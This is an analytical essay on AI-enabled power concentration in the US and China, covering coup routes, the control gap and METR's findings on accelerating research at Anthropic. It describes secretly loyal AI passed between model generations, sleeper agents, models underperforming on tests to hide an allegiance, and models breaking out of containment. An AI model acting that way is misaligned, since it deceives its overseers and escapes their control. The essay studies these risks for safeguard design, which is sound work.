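# How AI power concentration could unfold in the United States and China: which actors pose the greatest risk, and when

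## Who controls advanced AI in the United States and China, and how risk is compared over time

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of artificial intelligence by a person or small group to gain or keep power that nobody else can check. It is a concern because even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse, resign, leak or strike. AI that did their work would remove the need for their consent. The United States and China are the natural pair to compare because their developers (the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models) produce almost all of the strongest systems. The US government is now seeking more say over technology that American companies built, whereas China's ruling party has supervised developers from the start.

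Seizure means taking power one did not have, as when a company head uses AI to overthrow or sidestep an elected government. Entrenchment means making power one already has impossible to remove, as when a president arranges never to lose another election, or a party leader gets beyond the reach of colleagues who could once have forced a retirement. Entrenchment is harder to date than a coup because a leader may become irremovable over years, through steps that each look administrative. Seizure would probably lead to entrenchment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from a career-advice nonprofit, describes AI-enabled concentration as self-reinforcing, because the people in power could use their lead in AI to secure their regime. The essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* raises the possibility of states more stable and more totalitarian than any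 before.

### The actors in each country

In the United States, the people closest to the technology are the founders and chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies. They decide what to train, who may use a model before its release, and which projects get computing power. Boards, shareholders, employees and courts can restrain them, but how firmly depends on the company. At Anthropic, the founders hold a special class of share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that this share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up as a check on its governance.

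The president commands the armed forces and heads the executive branch, and senior officials under the president control contracts, classified networks and emergency powers. Congress, the courts and elections limit all of them. So far the executive has left much of AI safety to the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that most public knowledge of the risks comes from those companies. Military commanders should be considered separately from the president because, although they take orders from civilians, a commander could in principle act alone. Commanders who refuse unlawful orders are also one of the main obstacles to a president who wants to stay in power by force.

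In China, the Party-state fills the role of all these institutions. It consists of the Chinese Communist Party and the government, courts and armed forces the Party directs. Its top leader, Xi Jinping, is the Party's general secretary and chairs the commission that commands the military. No competitive election or independent court can remove whoever holds those posts, but rivals inside the Party might if enough of them joined forces. The military and security services would matter in any such attempt because they guard and monitor the leadership. Local governments run most daily administration and policing, and they try to attract their own technology firms. Founders own and manage many of the leading Chinese developers, which Beijing supervises through licences, access to computing power and Party channels.

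### Means, motive and opportunity

An actor on this list becomes dangerous only when it has means, motive and opportunity at the same time. Means are the AI systems, money or armed force with which the actor could overpower everyone who objects. Motive is a reason to try, and fear of prosecution, of a rival or of what someone else would do with the technology can be enough, even without a love of power. Opportunity is a situation in which others cannot see the attempt or cannot stop it in time.

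A chief executive would have the means to seize power if the company's AI could break into military networks, and a motive if the executive believed that the government was about to take over the company and misuse its models. A plan to seize power would probably leak while several hundred engineers still worked on those models and read the logs. If AI systems had replaced most of the engineers, the plan might not leak, and the executive would also have the opportunity.

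A head of government would more often lack the means. A president who expects to face prosecution after leaving office has a motive to stay, and a national emergency might offer the opportunity to deploy AI across the executive branch with little review. But as long as the president relies on people to carry out orders, an attempt to stay in power may fail because enough of them refuse.

The three conditions are interdependent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once they see a clear opening. If so, safeguards that remove the opportunity also weaken the motive. This helps people who design safeguards, because outsiders can examine a company's access rules or an army's command structure far more easily than a leader's intentions.

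### Three stages, and what it means to peak

Which actors have the means to concentrate power depends on how much work AI can do and where institutions use it. The main changes fall into three stages.

- **Stage 1, AI as a tool.** AI speeds up work, but companies, armies and governments still need many willing people.
- **Stage 2, automated AI research.** AI does most of the work of improving AI, so a leading developer may pull far ahead of its rivals and of the state.
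- **Stage 3, automated state functions.** AI does much of the work of soldiers, police and officials.

Stage 2 describes a developer and Stage 3 describes a state, so this order is likely but not fixed. A government that wants automated surveillance could have parts of Stage 3 in place before any developer automates its research. Forethought expects the stages to come close together. It argues that once AI automates research on software and chips, expert-level ability in weapons design, hacking and strategy might arrive at about the same time, and the resulting race in military technology would push armies to deploy quickly. But armies would still have to buy and build equipment and decide who commands it, which could take years. The United States and China could also reach a given stage at different times.

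An actor's peak risk is the stage at which that actor's chance of gaining unchecked power is highest. This is a different matter from which actor ranks first at that stage. Some invented figures make the difference plain:

| Chance of gaining unchecked power | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company founder | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Head of state | 3% | 4% | 10% |

The risk from the founder peaks at Stage 2, but the head of state is still twice as dangerous at that stage. Someone who knew only when each actor's risk peaks might conclude that founders are the main threat during Stage 2, while the ranking alone might lead people to ignore founders and miss the period when precautions against them would do the most good.

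Each figure has to be calculated on the assumption that nobody gained such power at an earlier stage. Otherwise, a very dangerous Stage 2 would make Stage 3 look safer than it is, because fewer scenarios would reach it with power still divided. The totals also depend on how long each stage lasts. If Stage 2 lasts six months and Stage 3 lasts twenty years, a founder could have a low total for Stage 2 but still be the more urgent problem because the risk per month is higher.

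### The control gap

The risk from company leaders depends largely on the control gap, the time between a developer gaining decisive capability and the state gaining working control of it. Decisive capability is AI strong enough that whoever alone controls it could overpower or bypass a government. Working control requires more than legal authority, because officials must be able to see what the systems are doing, direct them and stop them. If a developer gained decisive capability in March and officials gained working control in September, the gap would be six months. If officials already had working control in February, there would be no gap.

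How much progress a developer makes in a six-month gap depends on how fast AI is improving. If research runs at twice its former pace, the developer gains in six months what used to take a year. The state may also not know that the gap has opened. Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that no rule required developers to publicly disclose what their internal models could do, and that a model with a hidden allegiance could deliberately underperform on tests. The danger remains even if the state closes the gap, because the capability moves from a company leader to a president or a Party leader, who may or may not face better checks.

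### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors that could allow people to take power using advanced AI. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, persuasion and hacking, and is far more capable than the systems available when they wrote in spring 2025. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so they argue from mechanisms and imagined scenarios, and the strength of their argument depends on how plausible each step seems.

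**Singular loyalty** describes AI systems that their makers or owners openly build to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. In one Forethought scenario, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey presidential orders. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will carry out some unlawful orders. This scenario is more believable than a deliberate plot because no one has to be planning a coup when the military buys the robots.

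The paper argues that it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse a commander-in-chief, who has legitimate authority and may maintain that an order is legal. This difficulty would remain even if legislators, lawyers and officers insisted on lawful machines, which the paper considers likely. Machines would not have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Singular loyalty could be used against a state only from Stage 3, because the obedient systems must already be doing the work of soldiers or officials.

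**Secret loyalty** means that an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else. In the central scenario, a chief executive replaces research staff with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions, then tells those systems to give the next generation of models a hidden allegiance. Each generation helps to build its successor and passes the allegiance on. Eventually the military buys systems descended from these models, and tests fail to reveal whom they serve.

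Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. As of 2025, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and planting it in a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would have noticed. Automated research would remove those colleagues. It is unclear whether auditors could make up for their absence, which weakens the case both for and against this threat. Detection methods will also improve, and hiding an allegiance may prove no easier than finding one. But auditors could still fail if they have weaker AI than the company they inspect or no access to its training data. Secret loyalty would become practical only in Stage 2 and would not benefit whoever planted it until Stage 3.

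**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use certain AI capabilities. It can arise between developers, when rising costs or faster automated research leave one of them far ahead, or when a government merges several projects into one. It can also arise inside a developer, when safety rules keep the strongest models from the public and most employees but a chief executive or senior official obtains an exemption. In either case, a small group could already use Stage 2 models to plan a conventional power grab, find weak points in a constitution, or design and build weapons in secret. Hacking an army's autonomous weapons would only become possible in Stage 3, once the army has deployed them.

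One factor can help bring about another. A company leader can have a singularly loyal workforce within the company at Stage 2, years before any army has one, and can use it to plant secret loyalties. A head of state with exclusive access to a strong AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the armed forces. But the factors favour different people. Singular loyalty helps whoever already gives the orders, such as a president, a general or a Party leader, while secret loyalty helps whoever builds the systems. Exclusive access could help either, depending largely on the control gap.

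### Where things stand in December 2026

Private American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. In terms of power, both countries are still at Stage 1, because their armies, ministries and AI developers still need many willing people. However, the leading American companies are moving towards Stage 2, and the best public evidence of this concerns Anthropic.

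METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff examined internal data on model performance, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

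The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Progress has therefore fairly clearly sped up, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Progress may also be slower on messy work, of which seizing a government would be an extreme example, than on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

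AI research that moves twice as fast but is still led by humans falls short of Stage 2. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life", however, and METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways of meeting that threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The second is a doubling of pace, observed or expected,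 to two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic based its statement on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast, and it does not independently confirm METR's estimate of what had already happened.

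Even well-placed observers had trouble saying whether and when the acceleration reached the threshold of a factor of two. Anthropic's August risk report put it below that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already passed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point. On November 2, Anthropic also told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

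This uncertainty affects the control gap because a state that relies on a developer to report a decisive advance may hear of it late, even if the developer is candid. Outsiders would find it even harder to learn of such an advance. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. The reason is respectable, but the redactions leave nearly everyone outside the company unable to check the conclusion.

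Anthropic plans a safeguard that would make secret loyalties harder to plant. According to Zinner, the company intends to record all critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. The plan is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary and has changed often, with three new versions taking effect between late April and early July 2026.

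## The view that US risk passes from company leaders to the president and the military

On one view, US company leaders pose the greatest risk at Stage 2, because they might face few restraints except those they chose themselves, such as voluntary safety policies, which they can rewrite. The president and senior commanders, on this view, become the greater risk once the government controls the strongest models and the armed forces begin to replace people with AI.

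Company leaders come first in this view because they need nobody's permission to use their newest models. Tom Davidson, lead author of the Forethought report, said in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a company has exclusive access to these models by default. A president would have to intervene heavily in their development to get the same access. In April 2025, Davidson had told 80,000 Hours that a company could eventually run hundreds of millions of copies of a system better than top experts. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people plotting a seizure of power. Officials who did not know that such models existed could not demand access to them or prepare a defence.

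Two changes would then make the president a greater risk than company leaders. State control of an AI developer would give officials the exclusive access to its systems that executives had before, and automation of the armed forces would give whoever commands them forces that obey without having to be persuaded. The second change matters more. Davidson thought a president could stage a coup with obedient military systems alone, because the strategy would be obvious, but found it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough without them.

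### Why a president still depends on soldiers and officials

A president who gives an unlawful order today needs many people to carry it out. Davidson described US military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law, loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues feel the same way. He noted that Trump had run into friction with the military when he sought its help to deter certain protests. Civil servants can resist more quietly by interpreting an order narrowly, refusing it or telling a journalist about it.

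What soldiers expect one another to do matters as much as their loyalty. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a contest over expectations. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winner, so plotters try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and soldiers take the lack of any denial as confirmation. A minority can win this way even if most of the army prefers the old government, because no unit knows what the others will do. In an established democracy, the same logic works against the plotters, because each officer expects the others to refuse to join, which makes refusing fairly safe.

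Plotters who seize power must still run the country. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society. A government that could replace uncooperative workers with AI would have less reason to give up power.

Machines built to obey one leader would remove these limits, because they could not resign and their obedience would not depend on what other machines did. Davidson suggested that having 10% of a force loyal to the leader might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because programming machines to do nothing in a crisis sounds cautious. The president might not have to order a massacre. In the scenario Davidson described, drones clear protesters from the streets without shooting them all, and the president then ignores one check after another and dismisses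 officials who object.

Existing law may not settle whether a robot army could answer only to the president. Today's military AI follows instructions, and Forethought notes that human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If the army removes those operators, the machines will still follow instructions, but the legal check will be lost unless someone builds it into them. Davidson believed that a robot army answering only to the president would violate the intention of the Constitution. But the Constitution makes no provision for robot armies, and he was not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one.

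Forethought recommends command structures in which no single person controls enough military AI to stage a coup, either because orders pass through several human officers or because several senior officials must approve them. Congress could require such structures before the army buys the robots. The danger at Stage 3 therefore depends on both how many robots the army owns and how it arranges command of them.

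The Pentagon is already hurrying to adopt AI, though its forces are still mostly people. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Jackie Singh (2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum that ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum assumes an AI arms race and calls for systems whose components the military can replace at "commercial velocity". At that speed, testers would have less time to establish whose orders each new component follows.

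### The routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, as well as older methods that AI could make easier. Three of the four require the armed forces to have already deployed fully autonomous weapons widely, though not universally.

A head of state or senior commander could use an army of obedient machines to take power, without special access to a developer's models. Once enough machines loyal to that leader are in service, the leader orders them to act. If the machines check whether orders are legal, the leader can use AI to write a justification they will accept. People's reluctance to let a machine overrule a general makes this easier, because it favours designs that simply obey.

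A company executive is best placed to create a secretly loyal army, which requires automated AI research as well as automated military forces. The secret loyalty starts in the company's own models, so inspecting military systems when the military buys them could be years too late.

Davidson nevertheless saw serious obstacles to hiding an allegiance in military AI. An executive would have to worry about employees running unexpected tests, about records of the training data, and about a new detection method exposing the allegiance in a stored copy of the model five years later. The army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems to control its drones directly, rather than one general-purpose model, and the hidden allegiance would have to survive in enough of them while contractors and security officers looked for flaws. A president who openly demands obedient systems has no hidden allegiance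 to be discovered.

An executive, a president or a few officers with special clearance could try to hack the army if they had far better hacking tools than its defenders. The attacker would find many weaknesses at once, disable some autonomous weapons and take over others. A whole army could be vulnerable if one project's AI had designed most of its weapons in a rush, because they might share the same faults. In Forethought's scenario, the government has centralised AI development for national security, and only a small circle can use the strongest cyber tools. When the legislature resists, the president hacks the army's robots and imposes martial law.

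Seizing power with a privately built force requires AI that can design weapons and robots that can manufacture them without human workers who might raise the alarm, but it does not require an automated army. In Forethought's example, a company automates its own research, then office work, then physical labour. It earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones and sends the drones against key officials.

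A large industrial base is hard to hide, but this one looks commercial until its owner converts it to military use. Inspectors would therefore have to consider what a factory could make, regardless of its stated purpose. A head of state or a general could similarly abuse military procurement to assemble a personal guard.

In a conventional military coup with AI assistance, the army has automated much of its strategic advice but not its weapons, and most of its staff consult the same AI adviser. Officers with access to advanced cyber tools hack the adviser and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers no longer need a radio station to create the expectation of success that Naunihal Singh described.

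A head of government could use elected office to dismantle the checks on their power, and this route can begin at Stage 1. Davidson's main example was Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for reform. Almost all the checks on the executive disappeared over the next decade or two. AI could speed up each step. A government that lacks the staff to enforce all its laws could use cheap AI labour to watch its opponents and prosecute them selectively. It could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse to help, even in an electoral commission. And if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, its leader would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered.

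Exclusive access would also give a president campaign strategy and legal advice that no opponent could match. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at such political planning later than at coding or mathematics, because long political manoeuvres are harder to grade automatically in training than programs are. A president might therefore have AI that can do clerical work well before having AI that is superhuman at political strategy.

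These routes support the second half of the handover argument better than the first. An automated army clearly makes a president more dangerous, but it is less clear that company leaders pose a greater risk than the president at Stage 2. At that stage, secret loyalties in AI systems have no army to act through, and a private force still needs robots and factories, while an elected leader can already be weakening courts and election bodies. Company leaders would pose the greater risk at Stage 2 only if their lead in AI grew so fast that they could turn it into weapons, money or political influence before officials reacted. That possibility is a good reason for precautions, but it requires more steps to succeed than the president's route does.

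### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

The best-known prediction that the US government would take over AI development is *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do most human intellectual work. His model for the government project was the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

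Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would persuade officials to act. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought the government might work with the companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture, and did not think it had to own them.

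By December 2026, the expected alarm had come roughly on schedule, but the expected project had not begun. AI models had broken out of the systems meant to contain them, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures. In late September, the administration announced an executive order and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

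A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's job is to coordinate federal policy, and the companies' accord is voluntary, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that one member, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. But the companies have not merged, and they still train and own their models.

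The US government has an AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, a small fraction of the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected. The money funds research that uses AI rather than a state-run effort to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

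Some have also raised the idea of the government owning part of the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with AI companies in June 2026. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading company. A 5% stake would bring the state income but would not by itself let officials direct or stop a model.

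Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so the forecast has not failed yet. It was right that national security officials would become more involved but, so far, wrong about the form this would take. The comparison with the atomic bomb may be part of the reason. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The government started the Manhattan Project, whereas the AI companies already have their own capital, customers and lobbyists. Aschenbrenner recognised part of this difference and called the proposed project "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since private firms may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

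### Whether state control ends the danger or moves it

Aschenbrenner also thought that a government project was the least bad option. If private companies developed superintelligence, he argued, chief executives might be able to "literally coup the US government", and they would not need their employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. He wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies had collapsed the first time they were tested, whereas courts, elections and a legislature have restrained public power for centuries. He also noted that the US military could already seize the country but does not.

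Ackerman (2026) reached the same conclusion from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to oligarchs. The democratic argument is serious, because voters can dismiss a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money or question its director under oath. Outsiders have no comparable way to remove a founder who controls a company's shares. Forethought concedes that a single project could also spend more on safety, protect its models better against theft and escape the commercial race.

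Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that have stood the test of time. But in the same essay, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and calls for rapidly rebuilding the armed forces around it. This weakens the example, because a general's refusal matters much less if machines do the fighting. The record of military restraint comes from human armies, so it is poor evidence about armies of machines.

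State control would also end a check that private companies now provide, often unintentionally. An independent developer can refuse a contract, set conditions on how officials use its models or challenge the government in court. When several developers have similar models, they can help test each other's systems, and Congress, judges and journalists can buy AI about as good as the president's. Forethought argues that a single project would weaken these checks. It would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models and no comparable developer to audit them, and one hidden flaw could reach every system the government uses. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control in general, describing it as a demand that recurs with every major technological revolution.

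A transfer would change who is best placed to use each route:

| Route | While companies control the models | After the state takes control |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient army | President or commanders | President or commanders |
| Secretly loyal army | Company executives | Whoever runs the state project |
| Hacked army | Company executives | Officials and officers with access |
| Privately built force | An executive with an industrial near-monopoly | A president or general with a procurement budget |
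| Coup through false military advice | Company executives or officers with cyber tools | Officers with cyber tools |
| Dismantling checks | An elected leader using widely available AI | An elected leader with AI that opponents lack |

All of the routes remain possible, and the last becomes easier. The risk from companies may also continue. A secret loyalty planted before the takeover would remain in the models that the state inherits, and some company insiders might keep their positions in the project.

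How much accountability public control adds also depends on which part of the state takes control, and so far it has been the executive. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Tucker reported that lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while officials were secretly agreeing safety measures with companies. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, found that the Pentagon had bought shares in key suppliers without ever stating a legal basis, and judged its likely justifications unsound. The federal government now holds stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, described these stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy. Owning shares in a supplier is very different from commanding a superintelligence, but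 these cases make it harder to assume that courts and Congress would be involved from the start. Aschenbrenner recognized this problem, noting that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project and suggesting that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

Whether the state takes control of AI may matter less than whether it does so before or after the army automates. If it does so while soldiers still do the fighting, a president gains powerful AI advice but still has to persuade the army. After automation, the president would have both the strongest AI and a force that may be unable to refuse orders. The case for public control is therefore strongest at Stage 2, provided that Congress decides whom military machines obey before the army buys them in large numbers.

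Forethought would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary. If one went ahead, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation. Several organisations would sell access to the models, and courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments would oversee the work. This arrangement would sacrifice some secrecy and speed, the two things a president would be most reluctant to lose in a race with China.

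## The view that US company leaders keep their power inside a partnership with the state

One view holds that US company leaders would keep power even as the state gained control over AI. The state would gain this control piece by piece, through testing rules, contracts and security requirements, while the companies kept the engineers, the technical knowledge and the systems. Company leaders would have less freedom than before but more influence, because armies and ministries would rely on systems their companies had built. The rival argument, that risk passes from company leaders to the president, assumes that the companies lose whatever control the state gains.

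If this view is right, company leaders are most dangerous at Stage 3 rather than Stage 2, because once AI does much of the work of soldiers and officials, whoever shapes that AI has influence inside the state. A president with an obedient army could still be the greater danger at Stage 3, but the involvement of officials would not by itself make company leaders less dangerous.

### Control without ownership

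Hard nationalization means that the state owns or directly operates an AI developer, while soft nationalization leaves the developer private but gives the state control through contracts, testing, security rules and access rights. The main reason to expect the soft form is that ownership would cost a great deal and add little. Officials mainly want to control the uses that affect national security, such as hacking, weapons design and sales to China, and they can do that without also running the company's office software and subscription businesses.

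A takeover would also be hard to carry out. The government would have to compensate the owners, and some developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Google and Meta have built their models into their other products, so officials could not easily separate their AI divisions from their other businesses. Shareholders would sue, and many lawmakers believe private competition is the reason America leads. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in a foreign-policy journal, adds that disputes over liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution would be hard to settle quickly.

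Officials have many other levers, and they can pull them harder as they grow more worried:

| What officials want to control | Light lever | Heavy lever |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports on large training runs | Government staff stationed inside the company |
| Management | Regular consultation with a security panel | Official approval of directors and chief executives |
| Development | Notice of new capabilities | Permission before each large training run |
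| Customers | Identity checks | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory work for the government |

The US government has used some of the stronger forms of control in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. In 2008, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, though private investors still held shares.

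The legal obstacles to full ownership would matter less if officials came to believe superintelligence was close. A government that thought the country's survival was at stake could find the money and argue about the law later. Soft nationalization is a good forecast if the government is worried, but it becomes less reliable if the government panics.

### How control could escalate

The Cairo Review essay expects Washington to tighten its hold in steps:

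1. Visibility: companies report incidents and large computing clusters, submit models for evaluation and meet security requirements.
2. Conditional permission: officials gain access to the largest training runs and a say over risky releases, who may use the models, and whether a company may publish model weights (the files that let anyone run a model).
3. Operational integration: companies develop some models in classified settings, military and intelligence agencies come to depend on them, and the government directs part of the computing capacity.
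4. Hard nationalization: this becomes a serious option only if the earlier steps disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

Four triggers could bring operational integration closer or push Washington beyond it. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer admits that a general release would be unsafe. Second, officials might learn of a major training run too late or find that they could not evaluate a new model independently. Third, if the military came to depend on a company's models, the state would demand assured access and the right to override the company. Fourth, a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, could convince Washington that its lead was in danger.

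The Cairo Review presents several disputes of 2026 as early steps toward a partnership between US AI companies and the state. It describes the most likely result as something like the defence industry, with private ownership, public dependence, security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

Executives would not necessarily stay in control. The essay predicts that military dependence would make the state more demanding, whereas on the partnership view the same dependence gives the companies their power. Both could be right, because the more an army relies on one company's models, the more reason it has to control that company and the harder it is to do without it. The outcome would depend on whether officials could run, alter and check the systems if the company's leaders refused to help.

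Defence contractors and the government have depended on each other for decades without the contractors taking over the government. The only maker of a fighter aircraft can overcharge for it, but officials don't use the aircraft to make decisions about the company. They might use an AI model to assess its maker's bids, draft the security rules its maker has to follow, or advise on whether to break the company up.

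The essay also warns that American companies may keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces the government to intervene in a rush and improvise the legal basis. The government would then need the leading company's staff immediately, and the company's executives could ask for a lot in return.

### Project Fortress

80,000 Hours has imagined how such a bargain could go. In its scenario, set in 2029, a US company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. Fearing that China will overtake the United States, the government creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

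By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. It makes the main decisions on military AI purchases, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's architecture and subtly favour Apex, but weaker AI cannot detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually older Apex or Paradox models, hear that the merger serves the nation.

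By 2035, company systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what information the other members receive. The executives could take over the council openly but do not need to.

The story needs at least eight assumptions, several of them unstated:

1. Apex's lead lasts long enough to win it the seats and the supply contract, even though its rivals are only months behind.
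2. The government merges the projects but lets executives sit on the body that oversees them, when officials could have filled all nine seats.
3. One company supplies the council's advice, analysis and security, and nobody insists on an independent second opinion.
4. Apex's systems favour Apex, either because someone trained them to or because careless training produced the bias by accident.
5. Nobody can prove the bias from training records, from forecasts that turned out wrong or from employees willing to talk.
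6. Biased advice changes decisions. With three seats of nine, Apex would need two more votes for a majority, and officials have interests and sources of their own.
7. Apex and Paradox executives prefer sharing power to exposing each other.
8. Secrecy and fear of China keep Congress, the courts and voters from intervening, although the country would hold a presidential election in 2032.

If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 17% of the time. But they are not independent, because a very large lead for Apex would make it harder to find a second supplier, detect bias and resist the advice. Officials could most easily prevent the outcome by keeping a second supplier. They might plausibly not do so, because they merged the projects to win a race and would be reluctant to rely on a slower model.

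Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, described a looser version in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. In her scenario, political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, who compete over how much money the state will give people without jobs. Elections continue, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This version doesn't require a council or a single dominant company, because the executives of several evenly matched companies could share the influence. It would probably take longer, which would give journalists and voters more time to notice.

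### A company head who acts before the state arrives

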